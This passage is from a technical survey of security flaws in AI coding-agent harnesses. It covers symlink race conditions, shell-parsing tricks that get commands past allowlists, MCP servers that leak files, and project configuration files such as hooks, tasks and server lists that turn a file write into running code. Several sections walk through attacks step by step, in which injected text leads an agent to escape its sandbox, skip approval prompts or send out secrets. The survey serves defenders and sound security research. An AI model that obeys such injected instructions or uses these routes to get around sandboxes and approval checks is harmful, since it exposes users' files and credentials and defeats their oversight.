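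The attacker needs a process on the machine that is running at the right moment and has permission to change the right folder. A coding agent often starts such processes during normal work. Test runners, build tools and development servers run the project's code with permission to write in the project, and some stay open for hours. A hostile script can wait for the agent's next edit, or try again on the one after that. The attacker also has more time if the harness does anything slow between the check and the write, such as waiting for a user to answer a dialog.

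Jha's *Breaking the Workspace Boundary* documents a race of this kind in Claude Code 2.1.217 on macOS. The scenario starts with an ordinary request to run a project's tests and fix any failures. The tests launch a helper inside Claude Code's sandbox, then report that a file inside the project is missing. To create that file, Claude Code's edit tool checks the path twice, creates any missing folders, and then opens the path again to write. While the tool is creating folders, the helper replaces a parent folder with a link.

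In tests by CodeAnt AI, the security company that found the flaw, Claude Code refused a direct request to edit the outside file, and the sandbox stopped the helper from writing to it. The outside file stayed unchanged without the swap, but with it Claude Code replaced the file in all three runs and recorded no denied permissions. The tests used a scripted stand-in for the model, so they show that the harness fails once the model makes the edit, but they don't measure how often a real model would be tricked into making it. Anthropic rated the flaw 7.7.

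The flaw affected users who had turned on Claude Code's sandbox, which is off by default, and it removed part of the protection they had gained. Without the sandbox, a hostile test script can write to the outside file directly and doesn't need a race.

Claude Code's second check shortened the gap but did not close it. The edit tool also refused to follow a link in the last part of the path, but the swapped folder was higher up. Jha recommends keeping each checked folder open and working relative to it, so that the tool writes to the same folder it checked. In November 2026, a post by rulestack on DEV Community described CVE-2026-88968, a flaw with the same effect on macOS in versions of Claude Code before 2.1.251. It is probably the same flaw, which would mean that version 2.1.251 fixes it.

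The open-source agent OpenClaw has had at least two such races. MITRE's *Symlink Swap Race Condition in OpenShell FS Bridge Writes* (2026) describes one in OpenClaw's sandbox, which let attackers redirect writes outside the permitted folder until version 2026.4.22. PT Security's *PT-2026-25136* (2026) describes an earlier one, in which OpenClaw made its final check after opening the file. Opening a file for writing often empties it at once, so by the time the check failed, OpenClaw could already have wiped a file outside the folder or created a new one there. The fixed version opens an existing file without emptying it, checks what it has opened, and only then clears the contents.

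Researchers have paid these races little attention. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) sorted 39 papers in that field by topic and found only two about the gap between check and use. One of the two, *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025), looks at a slower version of the problem, in which the model itself does the checking. An agent reads something with one tool call and acts on it with the next, and what it read may change while the model is generating the second call.

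Lilienthal and Hong judged that 56 of 66 office-style tasks, such as handling messages and calendars, could go wrong in this way. In a simulated Slack workspace, the gap between two such calls averaged 1.7 seconds. Rewriting the user's prompts to discourage risky sequences only cut the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53, and an automatic monitor caught at most a quarter of the risky sequences. Joining the two calls into a single tool helped much more, cutting the gap to 0.07 seconds. That is a big improvement against accidental changes, but a program waiting for the gap can replace a folder with a link in far less time.

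## Shell commands and tool servers that the file checks do not cover

Even a flawless containment check covers only the harness's own file tools, and the model can change a file without them. It can propose a shell command that copies something to the file's path, or call a tool on an MCP server, which opens files itself. The harness can then check only the command's text or the tool's name and inputs, which don't have to mention the file that will change.

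Ashkenazi and Tsukerman's *Bad Vibes*, a talk at the 2026 security conference Black Hat Asia, reports that Claude Code's restrictions on sensitive files only partly covered `mv` and `cp`, the shell's move and copy commands. When users let the agent edit files without asking, it could also run these commands inside the workspace without asking. Claude Code blocked a direct move onto its settings file, but it did not block several other ways to get the same result, such as renaming the folder that held the file.

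Similarly, some agents' macOS sandboxes stopped a command from writing to a protected settings file but still let it move into place a folder that contained a different settings file.

### A copy that overwrote the agent's settings

The security company Adversa AI built an attack on the difference between file tools and shell commands, and it worked on command-line agents from five companies. Utevsky (2026), in *SymJack*, describes how it goes:

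1. A downloaded project contains an instruction file that tells the agent to copy some video files to another folder, using a shell command.
2. The agent asks for approval. Both file names in the dialog look like videos, and the user says yes.
3. The destination is a symbolic link that came with the project and leads to the agent's own configuration. The operating system follows the link and overwrites the configuration with the contents of the "video", which is really a settings file.
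4. When the user restarts the agent, it reads the new configuration and starts the attacker's program as an MCP server.

Utevsky demonstrated this on Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity CLI, Cursor's command-line agent, GitHub Copilot CLI and xAI's Grok Build. Several safeguards could have stopped the copy, but none checked the copy's destination.

| Safeguard | What it looked at | Why it missed the destination |
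|---|---|---|
| Workspace trust dialog | The folder as a whole, at the start | The copy came later |
| Warnings about sensitive files | The path in a file tool's request | The agent used a shell command |
| Approval dialog | The text of the command | The text named only the link |
| The model | The file names | Copying a file doesn't require reading it |
| Rules for project settings | Which settings a project may contain | They allowed settings that start MCP servers |

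Copilot came closest to detecting the problem. It warned about links that led outside the project, but the warning showed the link's own name or path instead of its destination. It gave no warning when a link led to another file inside the project.

That second case matters more, because four of the five companies' agents could be attacked through a configuration file inside the project. A containment check would have allowed the write even after resolving the link correctly. To block it, a harness also has to compare the canonical path with a list of sensitive files, for shell commands as well as file tools. The fifth company, Cursor, has a command-line agent that asks before using a project's MCP servers, so Utevsky aimed the link at the user's global configuration, which is outside the project.

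The attack takes slightly more than the one approval click that Utevsky reports for a developer's laptop. In the Claude Code demonstration, the user accepted the trust dialog, approved two copies and restarted the program. An automated build server might need no clicks, since teams often set agents there to trust the folder and approve every action. Utevsky gives no figures for how often a model follows the planted instructions or how often a user refuses the copy, so the attack's chance of success against an ordinary user is unknown. Anthropic has since made Claude Code's dialog more informative about links.

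Utevsky recommends that harnesses treat shell copies and moves as file writes and apply the same checks to them. This makes sense, but it requires the harness to work out what a command will do from its text, which developers have found very hard to get right.

### When the harness and the shell read a command differently

Asking users to approve every command would wear them out, so a harness usually keeps a list of commands it may run without asking. Such a list is hard to get right because a shell command is a small program, and one line can contain several commands.

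Suppose Ana has allowed `ls`, which lists files. The line `ls && date` runs `ls` and then `date`, which prints the date, so a harness that checks only the start of the line approves both commands. A command can also sit inside another one's input, through what is called command substitution. In `echo "$(date)"`, the shell runs `date` first and passes the result to `echo`, which prints it. Quotation marks, variables, comments and redirections (which can send a command's output to a file) have their own rules, which differ between shells. If the harness misses a command that the shell will run, Ana isn't asked to approve it.

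Gemini CLI had two such problems on Windows. A bug made it compare only the beginning of a line with the allowlist, so a line that began with an allowed command could also run any other command. After a first fix, Gemini CLI used PowerShell's own parser, which splits a line into its parts, and checked each command that the parser found. But PowerShell is also a programming language, so a line can start a program through a method call, which the parser doesn't class as a command. Because Gemini CLI checked only commands, Ashkenazi and Tsukerman were able to use a method call to start a program without approval.

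Bash, a common shell on Linux, can expand a variable's value again while a command runs, which caused problems for several developers in 2026. NVD's *CVE-2026-29783 Detail* explains that GitHub Copilot CLI could classify a command as "read-only" even though these expansions made it run hidden commands. Version 0.0.423 fixed the flaw. Zed's terminal tool had a closely related flaw until version 0.229.0, according to Enginsight's *CVE-2026-44462*.

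Mistral's agent Vibe also had this weakness. KIberblick's *Coding-Agenten* (2026), a German article on five advisories from mid-October, explains that Vibe's parser recognized only the harmless command at the end of a line, while bash also ran one hidden in a variable. Mistral fixed the flaw, CVE-2026-109429, rated 8.8 out of 10, in version 2.25.4 on September 12, a month before the advisory appeared. Separately, the security company Mindgard reported that Vibe didn't filter ordinary command substitution either.

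### Seven ways past one checker

Public records from August 2025 to October 2026 describe at least seven ways to get a command past the checker in Roo Code, an open-source agent.

The first of these involved a single ampersand, which lets one command start alongside another. Version 3.25.5 fixed it, according to *CVE-2025-57771* (2025), a record from INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute. Version 3.26.0 fixed a mistake with variables (NVD's *CVE-2025-58370 Detail*), and version 3.26.7 fixed one in the checks for another shell, zsh (OSV's *CVE-2025-65946*, 2025).

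The checker had a further flaw, according to a March record in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-30307* (2026): it did not account for command substitution. That record may overstate the problem or describe an older version, because NVD's *CVE-2026-63108 Detail* (2026), published in July, describes a guard against substitutions that missed only nested ones. Another flaw arose because the checker and bash identified the start of a comment differently. VulnCheck's *Roo-Code 3.54.0 Auto-Approve Bypass via Shell Parser Word-Boundary Mismatch* classifies it as CWE-436, "Interpretation Conflict", which covers programs that interpret the same input differently.

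The October flaw, CVE-2026-110202, came from the way Roo Code handled redirections. KIberblick explains that Roo Code removed redirections before comparing a command with the allowlist, but left part of one form of redirection in place. The remaining text began with an allowed command name. Bash treated that name as a file to write to and ran the words after it as the command.

Roo Code's users won't get a fix for this flaw or for the ones involving nested substitutions and comments. All three affect version 3.54.0, the last release before the developers archived the project in May 2026. The flaws matter only to people who turned on automatic approval of commands, which INCIBE notes is off by default. But the extension still installs and runs, and some of those people are presumably still using it.

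Each repair added support for one more piece of shell syntax but left other syntax unhandled. A safer design would automatically approve only commands made up of a program name and simple inputs, and ask the user about any line containing syntax that the checker doesn't fully handle. The harness could also start approved programs directly, so that no shell reinterprets the line. Either way, users would have to answer more approval prompts, because agents often combine several commands in one line.

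Even perfect parsing doesn't help if the list of safe commands is too broad. Before version 1.0.4, Claude Code's list let the agent read a file and send its contents over the network without asking the user, according to Enginsight's *CVE-2025-55284*.

Ashkenazi and Tsukerman point out that commands on the allowlist usually run outside the sandbox. One mistake in parsing a command can therefore bypass both the approval dialog and the sandbox.

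### The Black Hat findings by product

Ashkenazi and Tsukerman, of the security company Palo Alto Networks, sent vendors more than 80 reports before they stopped counting. Their talk lists the reports by product in three groups, which the table below combines. The last column includes CVE numbers that the vendors had reserved but not yet made public.

| Product | Command injection | File access | Sandbox escapes | CVE numbers |
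|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 4 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Cursor | 3 | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| Codex | 1 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Kiro (Amazon) | 4 | 5 | – | 0 |
| Gemini CLI | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Antigravity (Google) | – | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Copilot in VS Code | 1 | 2 | – | 1 |
| Windsurf | – | 3 | – | 0 |
| Roo Code | 2 | 1 | – | 2 |
| Amp | 1 | 1 | – | 0 |
| Cline | 1 | 1 | – | 2 |
| Eleven others, one report each | 7 | 4 | – | 6 |
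| Total | 26 | 42 | 13 | 17 |

The talk gives a total of 43 file-access reports, but its rows add up to 42. It also gives a total of 18 CVE numbers, but its lists contain 17.

Command injection here means getting an unapproved command past the harness, as in the Gemini CLI case. The file-access group includes the odd spellings of protected paths that Cursor and others missed, and the move and copy commands in Claude Code. One of the sandbox escapes involved a temporary folder that Claude Code let sandboxed commands write to. A command could replace the folder with a link to the top directory. When Claude Code set up the next command's sandbox, it resolved the link and let that command write anywhere below the top directory.

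The table doesn't reliably show which product is safest, because the researchers may have spent longer on some products than on others, and a few of the products share code. Roo Code began as a copy of Cline, and Kilo Code, one of the eleven others, grew out of Roo Code. CVE numbers are even less useful for comparison. Codex had ten reports and no CVE numbers, while Cline had two reports and two CVE numbers, so Codex would look safer to anyone comparing them by CVE numbers alone.

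### Tool servers and who starts them

An MCP server on Ana's machine normally runs with all of her permissions, and approving a tool call doesn't limit the server to the files named in the call. The protocol lets the harness tell a server which folders to work in. But Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *My Credentials, Please* that the protocol leaves enforcement to the server or the environment it runs in.

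A tool server may also run shell commands and check them against its own allowlist, which can have the same weaknesses. VulnCheck's *cli mcp server 0.2.5 command allowlist bypass via shell substitution* describes a server whose allowlist check missed command substitution when users turned on support for shell operators.

A harness can at least ask before it starts a server that a project brings along. Claude Code does so in interactive sessions, but in scripted runs it has nobody to ask and loads the project's servers anyway, as KIberblick notes. Three of the October advisories concern servers that could start without such a question:

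- JetBrains's Junie CLI could run code through the MCP configuration of an untrusted project. Version 26.8.3 fixed this flaw, CVE-2026-111091.
- ZCode, from the Chinese company Z.ai, connected to every server that a project listed as soon as the user opened the project. The flaw, CVE-2026-88755, affects version 3.11.2.6792, and it's unclear whether later versions fix it.
- Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK for Python, a toolkit for building agents, passed session IDs to Claude Code unchecked. Claude Code read an ID that began with a hyphen as a command-line option, and such an option could define a new server to start. This flaw, CVE-2026-96620, affected only applications that accepted session IDs from outsiders. Version 0.2.121 fixed it.

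### How a Git server read files outside its repository

Asking the user for approval before a server starts doesn't help much if they want the server and its code has a flaw. Anthropic's Git MCP server, which gives agents tools for working with a repository, is an example.

Git records changes in two steps. The user first stages a file, which copies its contents into Git's own storage, and then commits the staged changes to the project's history. In the flaw CVE-2026-27735, an agent acting on injected text could use the first step to read a file elsewhere on the machine:

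1. The agent calls `git_add`, the server's staging tool. It names the correct repository, but the path of the file to stage contains ".." parts that lead outside.
2. The server hands the path to a library called GitPython, which doesn't check that the file lies inside the repository. The library copies the file's contents into Git's storage.
3. The agent calls `git_diff_staged`, which shows what has changed in the staged files. The response contains the text of the outside file.

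A user who approves each call separately could easily miss this. The first call only confirms that it staged a file, and the second doesn't need to mention the outside path. By then the file's contents are in the conversation with the model. They could also leave the machine if the agent later commits the staged file and pushes it to a shared server, as GitLab's *CVE-2026-27735* (2026) warns.

Version 2026.1.14 fixed the flaw by staging files through Git's command-line program, which rejects paths outside the repository. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-27735* (2026) rates the flaw as medium severity, with a CVSS 4.0 score of 6.4.

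A check against the repository's top folder would have stopped this attack, but not an earlier one on the same server. The tool `git_init` created a new repository in whatever folder the request named, including one that held the user's login keys. Later calls could stage and display the keys without leaving that repository. As with Cursor's working-directory flaw, the model could set the boundary that the check was supposed to enforce. The developers removed `git_init` in version 2025.9.25. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-68143.

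### Testing servers with fake credentials

Huang and colleagues built a program called MCP-FSD to find such flaws across many servers. It uses a language model to read a server's code and flag tools that open files without properly checking the path. For each tool it tests, MCP-FSD then draws a boundary around the files the tool should need. The model drafts this boundary from the server's launch settings and the tool's description and inputs, and the program widens it to include files the code needs to run.

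MCP-FSD next plants a file of fake credentials outside the boundary and runs three tests:

1. It makes a hostile request without a sandbox. The response has to contain the fake credentials, which shows that the tool can leak a file.
2. It makes an ordinary request inside a sandbox that enforces the boundary. The request has to succeed, which shows that the boundary isn't so tight that it breaks the tool.
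3. It repeats the hostile request inside the sandbox. This time the credentials must not appear.

On the unpatched Git server, staging the planted file and requesting a diff returned the credentials. Inside the sandbox, the same steps worked for a normal file but failed with a permission error for the planted one.

The program confirmed 150 cases in this way. In 136, the evidence was the exact text of the fake credentials, and in the other 14 it was something else, such as a file the tool had written. A plain path was enough in 144 cases, while six needed a valid document, such as a Word file, with the path inside it. Only 38 cases involved bypassing an existing check.

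The paper also concludes that operating-system isolation reliably contains these tools without disrupting their normal use. The tests support this less than it seems. MCP-FSD counted a case as confirmed only if the sandbox stopped the attack and allowed the ordinary request, so all 150 confirmed cases had to be sandbox successes. Each case also included only one ordinary request, which is little evidence that the tool's other uses would still work.

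### Why the counts are not a prevalence rate

Dividing one of the study's numbers by another does not give the share of MCP servers that are vulnerable, because the numbers count different things and the researchers selected what to test at almost every stage.

| Stage | Count | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Catalogue | 21,097 | Listings in nine registries |
| Startup | 7,222 | Local open-source servers that the researchers tried to run |
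| Triage | 4,806 | Servers that started and listed their tools |
| Label mismatch | 787 | Triaged servers with file capabilities but no file-system label |
| Code scan | 2,818 of 4,292 | Scanned servers in which the language model flagged a possible flaw |
| Confirmed | 150 | Tools that failed against an inferred boundary |
| Disclosed | 13 | Findings that the researchers reported to developers |

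The 787 servers, 16.4% of those triaged, can handle files even though their categories suggest some other purpose. This figure is the most likely to mislead. The mismatch is often harmless, as when a server that gives an agent long-term memory has to save its notes somewhere. A language model assigned both the categories and the capabilities, and the researchers had no independent labels to check them against. They call the result a coarse screening signal.

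The 150 confirmed cases aren't a random sample either. MCP-FSD picked candidates that seemed likely to return file contents, and the paper doesn't report how many it tested without success. Each case is a tool paired with a boundary, so one server can account for several. The boundary is a guess about what the tool should be allowed to do, and the researchers did not measure how often it's right. They report 99.5% precision for one of their classifiers, but that figure measures the code scan on 300 hand-labelled tools, not the accuracy of the boundaries.

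The servers that ran also differ from MCP servers in general. One registry, PulseMCP, supplied 84% of those that started, and 97% of the servers in the later stages were written for Node or Python. Only about 12% of the Rust servers started. The study excluded remote servers.

The abstract reports 13 security advisories, but the body of the paper describes them as 13 reports to developers, with fixes or CVE numbers still pending. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the 13 include the two Git server flaws. Anthropic's advisory for the `git_init` flaw credits the original report to an outside researcher, Yarden Porat.

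The counts could still understate the problem, because the tests mainly checked for file contents in a tool's response. They would usually miss a tool that writes to the wrong place and returns nothing unusual. Huang and colleagues separately tested one such server, mcp-architect. It built a storage path from a project ID in the request without checking where the path led, and it wrote a test file outside its storage folder.

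## How a written file becomes running code

On a developer's machine, writing a text file often leads to running code, because many programs read settings files and some settings are commands. On a Mac, for example, the shell runs every line of a file called `.zshrc` in Ana's home directory each time she opens a terminal. If an agent adds a line to that file, the line runs with Ana's full permissions the next time she opens a terminal. No approval dialog appears, because the shell is running the command and the agent is no longer involved.

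So an attacker who can get one well-chosen file changed doesn't need a way to run commands. Another program will do that later.

### Files that other programs act on

| What acts on the file | Examples | When | Usual location |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shell | Startup files such as `.zshrc` | When the user logs in or opens a terminal | Home directory |
| The editor | Task files in `.vscode`, a project's own copy of Python | When the project opens, or when the editor notices the file | Workspace |
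| Git | Its configuration file, hook scripts | During ordinary commands such as `git status` | Workspace |
| The harness | Hooks, permission settings, lists of MCP servers | At startup, or at set moments in a session | Workspace or home directory |
| The agent's sandbox | The helper program that confines shell commands | With the next command | Outside the workspace |

In Cursor, attackers could overwrite the shell's startup files and the sandbox helper only because writes could land outside the workspace. A working containment check prevents such writes, but it doesn't protect the files that the editor, Git and the harness read from inside the project, because the agent is supposed to write there.

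Teams keep such files in the project so that everyone who clones it gets the same build steps and tools. This was fairly safe as long as people wrote the files and colleagues reviewed them. An agent can now write one during a session, and another program may act on it seconds later.

### Two flaws from 2025

GitHub Copilot's agent in VS Code could once turn off its own approval dialogs. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, a security blog post, explains that the agent could write files in the workspace without asking, and that VS Code read a permission setting from one of those files. Injected text could get the agent to change that setting. The settings file contained no commands, but the change turned off all approval prompts, so the agent could then run shell commands freely.

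Microsoft received the report on June 29, 2025, and fixed the flaw, CVE-2025-53773, in its August updates. The company was already tracking the problem, and two other researchers seem to have found it independently, so it probably wasn't hard to spot. The blog's demonstration used VS Code, but MITRE's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) lists 17.14.12 as the fixed version of Visual Studio 2022, a separate Microsoft program.

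A related flaw that summer, CVE-2025-54135, involved Cursor's list of MCP servers. Cursor asked for approval before the agent edited an existing list, but not before it created a new one. In a project without a list, injected text could get the agent to write one, and Cursor would start the program listed in it. Cursor fixed this in version 1.3.9.

Both editors now require approval before the agent changes configuration files listed as sensitive. This only works if the list is complete. The blog's author had already warned Microsoft about VS Code's task file, and pointed out that developers often use several agents in one project, so one agent can rewrite another's configuration.

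### The hook file that Cursor trusted

Cursor's next flaw of this kind involved another agent's configuration. Claude Code reads its hooks (automatic commands) from settings files in a project's `.claude` folder. Cursor supports the same format, presumably so teams can use the same hooks in both products. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-48124 Detail* (2026), versions of Cursor before 3.0.0 could run hook commands from `.claude/settings.local.json` without dedicated approval from the user.

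Cohen (2026), in *The hook was already in the workspace*, describes how an agent confined by Cursor's sandbox could use this to run a command outside it:

1. The agent writes a script and a hook file in the workspace. The sandbox permits both writes.
2. The hook file tells Cursor to run the script when the agent finishes its turn.
3. The agent replies to the user, and the turn ends.
4. Cursor's hook engine, which works outside the sandbox, reads the file and runs the script with the user's permissions.

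The test script only opened the Calculator app, a common harmless stand-in for an attacker's program. If the agent had proposed the same command in the ordinary way, the sandbox and approval rules would have applied.

Cohen gave the agent its instructions directly, so the test doesn't show how often a model would follow them if they were hidden in a document. But an attacker may not need the model to follow any instructions. According to NVD, a malicious workspace could also supply the hooks, and Cursor leaves workspace trust off by default. If someone cloned such a project and asked the agent a harmless question, the attacker's command could have run as soon as the agent finished answering.

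The flaw scored 8.5 out of 10 under CVSS 4.0. NVD lists it as code injection (CWE-94) and use of functionality from an untrusted source (CWE-829). NVD published the record on June 15, 2026, more than ten weeks after Cursor 3.0 came out.

Cohen thinks this happened because developers concentrate on their own product's configuration folder and assume that supporting another product's format is harmless. That seems plausible, though Cursor hasn't publicly confirmed it. Cohen recommends that an editor ask before running any hook from the workspace, and show both the command and the file it came from. Better still, hooks could run in the same sandbox as the agent's shell commands. NVD doesn't specify which of these Cursor did.

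### Seven findings in four products

The hook flaw was one of seven findings that the security company Pillar published in July 2026. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) sorts them into four types of failure.

| Finding | Product | Type of failure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hook file | Cursor | Project configuration that acts as code | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Replaced copy of Python | Cursor | Project configuration that acts as code | Fixed in 3.1.2 |
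| Git folder under another name | Cursor | Project configuration that acts as code | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Task file | Antigravity | Project configuration that acts as code | Google lowered its severity |
| Git command that writes a file | Codex | Command trusted by its name | Fixed in 0.95.0 |
| Docker's background service | Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI | Powerful service outside the sandbox | Fixed in Cursor 3.0.0 only |
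| Unblocked macOS feature | Antigravity | Sandbox that blocks only listed operations | Google lowered its severity |

In the four configuration cases, the agent stayed within its limits. It wrote files it was allowed to write, and a trusted program outside the sandbox later used them.

For Python, that program was an extension that comes with Cursor. Python projects often contain a virtual environment, a folder with the project's own copy of Python and its libraries. The extension looks for these folders and runs each copy of Python to check its version. In *The sandbox let me edit a venv, and something else ran it*, Lisichkin (2026) replaced that copy with a script, which the extension ran outside the sandbox. Blocking writes to the usual folder names wouldn't have helped, because the extension recognizes an environment by its files. The attack also worked from folders called `data_cache`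 and `build_output`. The CVE number was still pending in Pillar's post, but NVD's *CVE-2026-73217 Detail* (2026) supplied it in August, with a score of 7.7.

Git's configuration file can name helper programs for Git to run. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-26268* (2026) records that an agent in Cursor versions before 2.5 could write to this file or add Git hooks, and so run code outside the sandbox. Cohen (2026), in *Git directories do not have to be called .git*, later found a way around Cursor's protection. The sandbox blocked writes to `.git/config`, but Git lets a repository keep its configuration in a folder with a different name. The agent could create such a repository and name a helper program in its configuration. Cursor's Git extension then detected the new repository and ran Git on it outside the sandbox, which started the helper.

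Antigravity is built on VS Code, which can run a project's tasks automatically when the folder opens. *A time bomb in .vscode* (Lisichkin, 2026) showed that Antigravity's file tools blocked writes to `.git` and several files in `.vscode` but allowed writes to the file that defines these tasks. Nothing ran until the user restarted the editor and reopened the project, so the injected text also made the agent ask for a restart.

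Codex ran certain Git commands without approval and outside the sandbox because it classified them as read-only. One of these commands, `git show`, has an option that saves its output to a file. In *GitPwned*, Fogel (2026) used this option to overwrite Git's configuration, so that the next `git diff` started a program of the attacker's choice. The first reviewers of Fogel's report couldn't reproduce the attack because the model refused the injected instruction. Fogel replied that a model may refuse nine times and comply on the tenth, and that nothing else in Codex would then have stopped the command. OpenAI accepted the report and scored the flaw 8.6. According to *WS-2026-0013* (2026), an entry in Mend.io's vulnerability database, Codex now inspects the options of Git commands and requires approval for any that do more than read.

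The remaining two findings don't depend on a configuration file. Docker Desktop, which many developers use to run software in isolated containers, has a background service with wide access to the machine. In *One Docker socket to rule them all*, Lisichkin (2026) had three sandboxed agents ask this service for a container that could reach the user's home directory. Through that container, the agent could write to the shell's startup file. The attack required network access for all three agents. Antigravity's macOS sandbox allowed everything that its rules did not specifically forbid. In *Escaping Antigravity's Allow-Default Seatbelt*, Lisichkin (2026) used a forgotten feature to make macOS launch a program outside the sandbox.

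Only Cursor has fixed the Docker problem, though Pillar's summary lists it as fixed. NVD's *CVE-2026-73218 Detail* confirms Cursor's fix. OpenAI agreed that the behavior wasn't intended and paid for the report, but classed it as informational, because Codex denies access to such services unless the user's settings allow it. The Gemini CLI team replied that its documentation already covered the risk.

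Google judged both Antigravity findings valid but difficult to exploit. This is partly fair for the macOS finding, because the user had to turn off Secure Mode, which is on by default, and let the agent run every command without asking. The judgment is less convincing for the task file, which worked despite Secure Mode and required only a restart.

Pillar sells a product that monitors what other programs do with an agent's files, so it has an interest in presenting this as a new kind of threat. Most of its demonstrations also gave the agent direct instructions. Still, the vendors' fixes and advisories confirm Pillar's central point for Cursor and Codex.

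### Servers that start once a folder is trusted

A dangerous file can also arrive with a project, before the agent has written anything. In May 2026, Utevsky, in *TrustFall*, reported that Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor's command-line agent and GitHub Copilot CLI could all start a project's MCP servers as soon as the user trusted the folder. Starting a server runs whatever command the project's server list contains, before the model does anything. All four trust dialogs had "yes" selected in advance, so pressing Enter was enough. (In the later SymJack attack, the harmful settings arrived after this point, through a file copy that the user approved.)

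Gemini CLI's dialog listed the servers by name. Cursor's warned about MCP servers without listing them, and the other two did not mention them.

Claude Code normally asks the user separately whether to approve a project's servers, but the project's own settings could approve them instead. Utevsky points out that Anthropic treated other risky settings more strictly. For example, when a project tried to turn off permission checks, Claude Code showed a red warning with refusal preselected. It showed no such warning for settings that approved servers, even though a server can do harm without any decision by the model.

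An older version of Claude Code's trust dialog warned that a project's server list could run code and offered to open the project with MCP turned off. Version 2.1 instead asked a general question about whether the user created or trusts the project. It also said Claude Code would be able to "read, edit, and execute files here", which understates the access of a server, because it can reach any file the user can.

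Anthropic declined the report. In its view, a user who trusts a folder has agreed to the project's whole configuration, so whatever starts afterwards is working as designed. Utevsky accepts that Anthropic can draw the line there but objects that users can't give informed consent to something the dialog doesn't mention. This objection seems strong enough to justify changing the dialog, regardless of where the line should be. The current dialog lists the actions and directories a project asks for, which gives users at least some of this information.

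The company had fixed related problems that took effect without the user's trust. Version 1.0.111 fixed CVE-2025-59536, in which a project's servers started before the trust dialog appeared, and version 2.1.53 fixed CVE-2026-33068, in which a project's settings could skip the dialog.

Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) explains that since version 0.129.0, Codex has skipped a project's command hooks until the user reviews them, even in a trusted folder. A changed hook needs a new review, but the review covers only the hook's definition, so the script it calls can change without another review. In Datadog's tests, a project's MCP server started right after the user trusted the folder, without a separate review. A project could change where Claude Code looked for Git, so that its startup routine ran a program from the repository instead.

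A tool can also keep trusting a project after its files change. According to Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever*, Gemini CLI showed the user a project's list of servers the first time but loaded later changes to the list without asking again. An update could therefore make a harmless project dangerous after the user had trusted it.

Criminals already use this approach. In a campaign cited by Datadog Security Labs, fake recruiters persuaded developers to clone and trust a project as part of a job interview, and VS Code then ran a task from it. In another case, three malicious software packages installed Claude Code hooks that ran whenever the developer reopened the project.

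### Why build machines are worse placed

Many teams have a build machine that automatically downloads each proposed change to a project, builds the software and tests it. Some now run a coding agent there too. Whoever proposes a change may also control the configuration files that the agent reads, and nobody is at the machine to answer a dialog.

Anthropic's official GitHub action runs Claude Code on build machines. As in other scripted runs, the trust dialog never appears, and Utevsky found that the action also enables the project's MCP servers automatically. A proposed change can therefore run a program just by including a server list. In a test on Adversa AI's own repository, the program sent the build machine's environment variables, including a planted fake secret, to an outside address within seconds.

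The test doesn't show how many real projects give a stranger's change access to their credentials. In those that do, the damage can be far greater than on a laptop, because build machines often hold cloud passwords, software release keys and signing certificates. With these, an attacker could send altered software to everyone who uses the product. Check Point Research warned of the same danger after finding that Codex automatically ran commands from a project's configuration. OpenAI fixed that flaw, CVE-2025-61260, in version 0.23.0, according to TechNadu's *Codex CLI Flaw Allowed Silent Remote Code Execution Through Malicious Repository Configurations*.

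Utevsky advises teams not to run Claude Code unattended on machines that handle untrusted changes. On developers' own machines, an administrator-controlled settings file can block project servers, and a cloned project cannot override it.

### Protecting files inside the workspace

An agent that can write anywhere in the workspace can also write to hook files, task files and server lists. These files need as much protection as the user's shell startup file, because changing any of them can cause a command to run on the user's machine. A harness should therefore treat a write to one of them like a request to run a command, whichever tool makes the write.

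It can't simply forbid such writes, since Ana may well want her agent to add a task or set up a Python environment. Any list of familiar filenames will also have gaps because, as Datadog Security Labs notes, any program can treat its settings as code to run. An operating-system sandbox can enforce such a list for shell commands, but it can't identify the files the list misses.

Lisichkin argues that editors should stop automatically running configuration that an agent wrote. This would be more reliable than having the harness guard individual files, and extending the rule to every untrusted project would also cover files that arrive with a clone. But the company that makes the agent often doesn't control the program that reads the file. Microsoft makes the Python extension that Cursor uses, and Git has its own developers. Until those programs change, the harness has to guard the files it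 knows about.

Much of what an agent writes is ordinary source code, which Ana will eventually run herself. She can read that code or test it in a container first, but a hook or an automatic task may run before she can do either.

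## Confining file access with the operating system

A harness can close the gap between checking a path and using it by having the operating system open the file and enforce the boundary in a single request.

### Opening files from a held directory

When Ana opens her shop project, the harness opens the project folder and keeps it open. The operating system gives it a handle, which refers to that particular directory even if another program later renames it. From then on, the harness requests every file relative to the handle:

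```
workspace = open_directory("/home/ana/shop")    # once, at the start

write_file(path, text):
    file = open_beneath(workspace, path)        # lookup and check together
    if that failed: stop, and refuse or ask Ana
    replace the contents of file with text
```

On Linux, `open_beneath` can be implemented with the system call `openat2` and the flag `RESOLVE_BENEATH`. According to its manual page, *openat2(2)*, the call has existed since Linux 5.6, and with this flag it fails if any part of the lookup leads outside the held directory.

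Ana's forgotten link, `notes.txt`, now does no harm:

1. The kernel (the core of the operating system) starts in the held `shop` directory and finds that `notes.txt` is a symbolic link.
2. It reads the stored path, `../garden/todo.txt`, and continues from `shop`.
3. The two dots would lead above the held directory, so the kernel stops and returns an error.
4. The harness has no open file to write to. It tells Ana that `notes.txt` leads out of the project, and her gardening list survives.

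If the link had pointed to the relative path `docs/todo.txt`, the kernel would have followed it, because that path stays inside the project. The kernel rejects absolute links, even those that lead back into the project.

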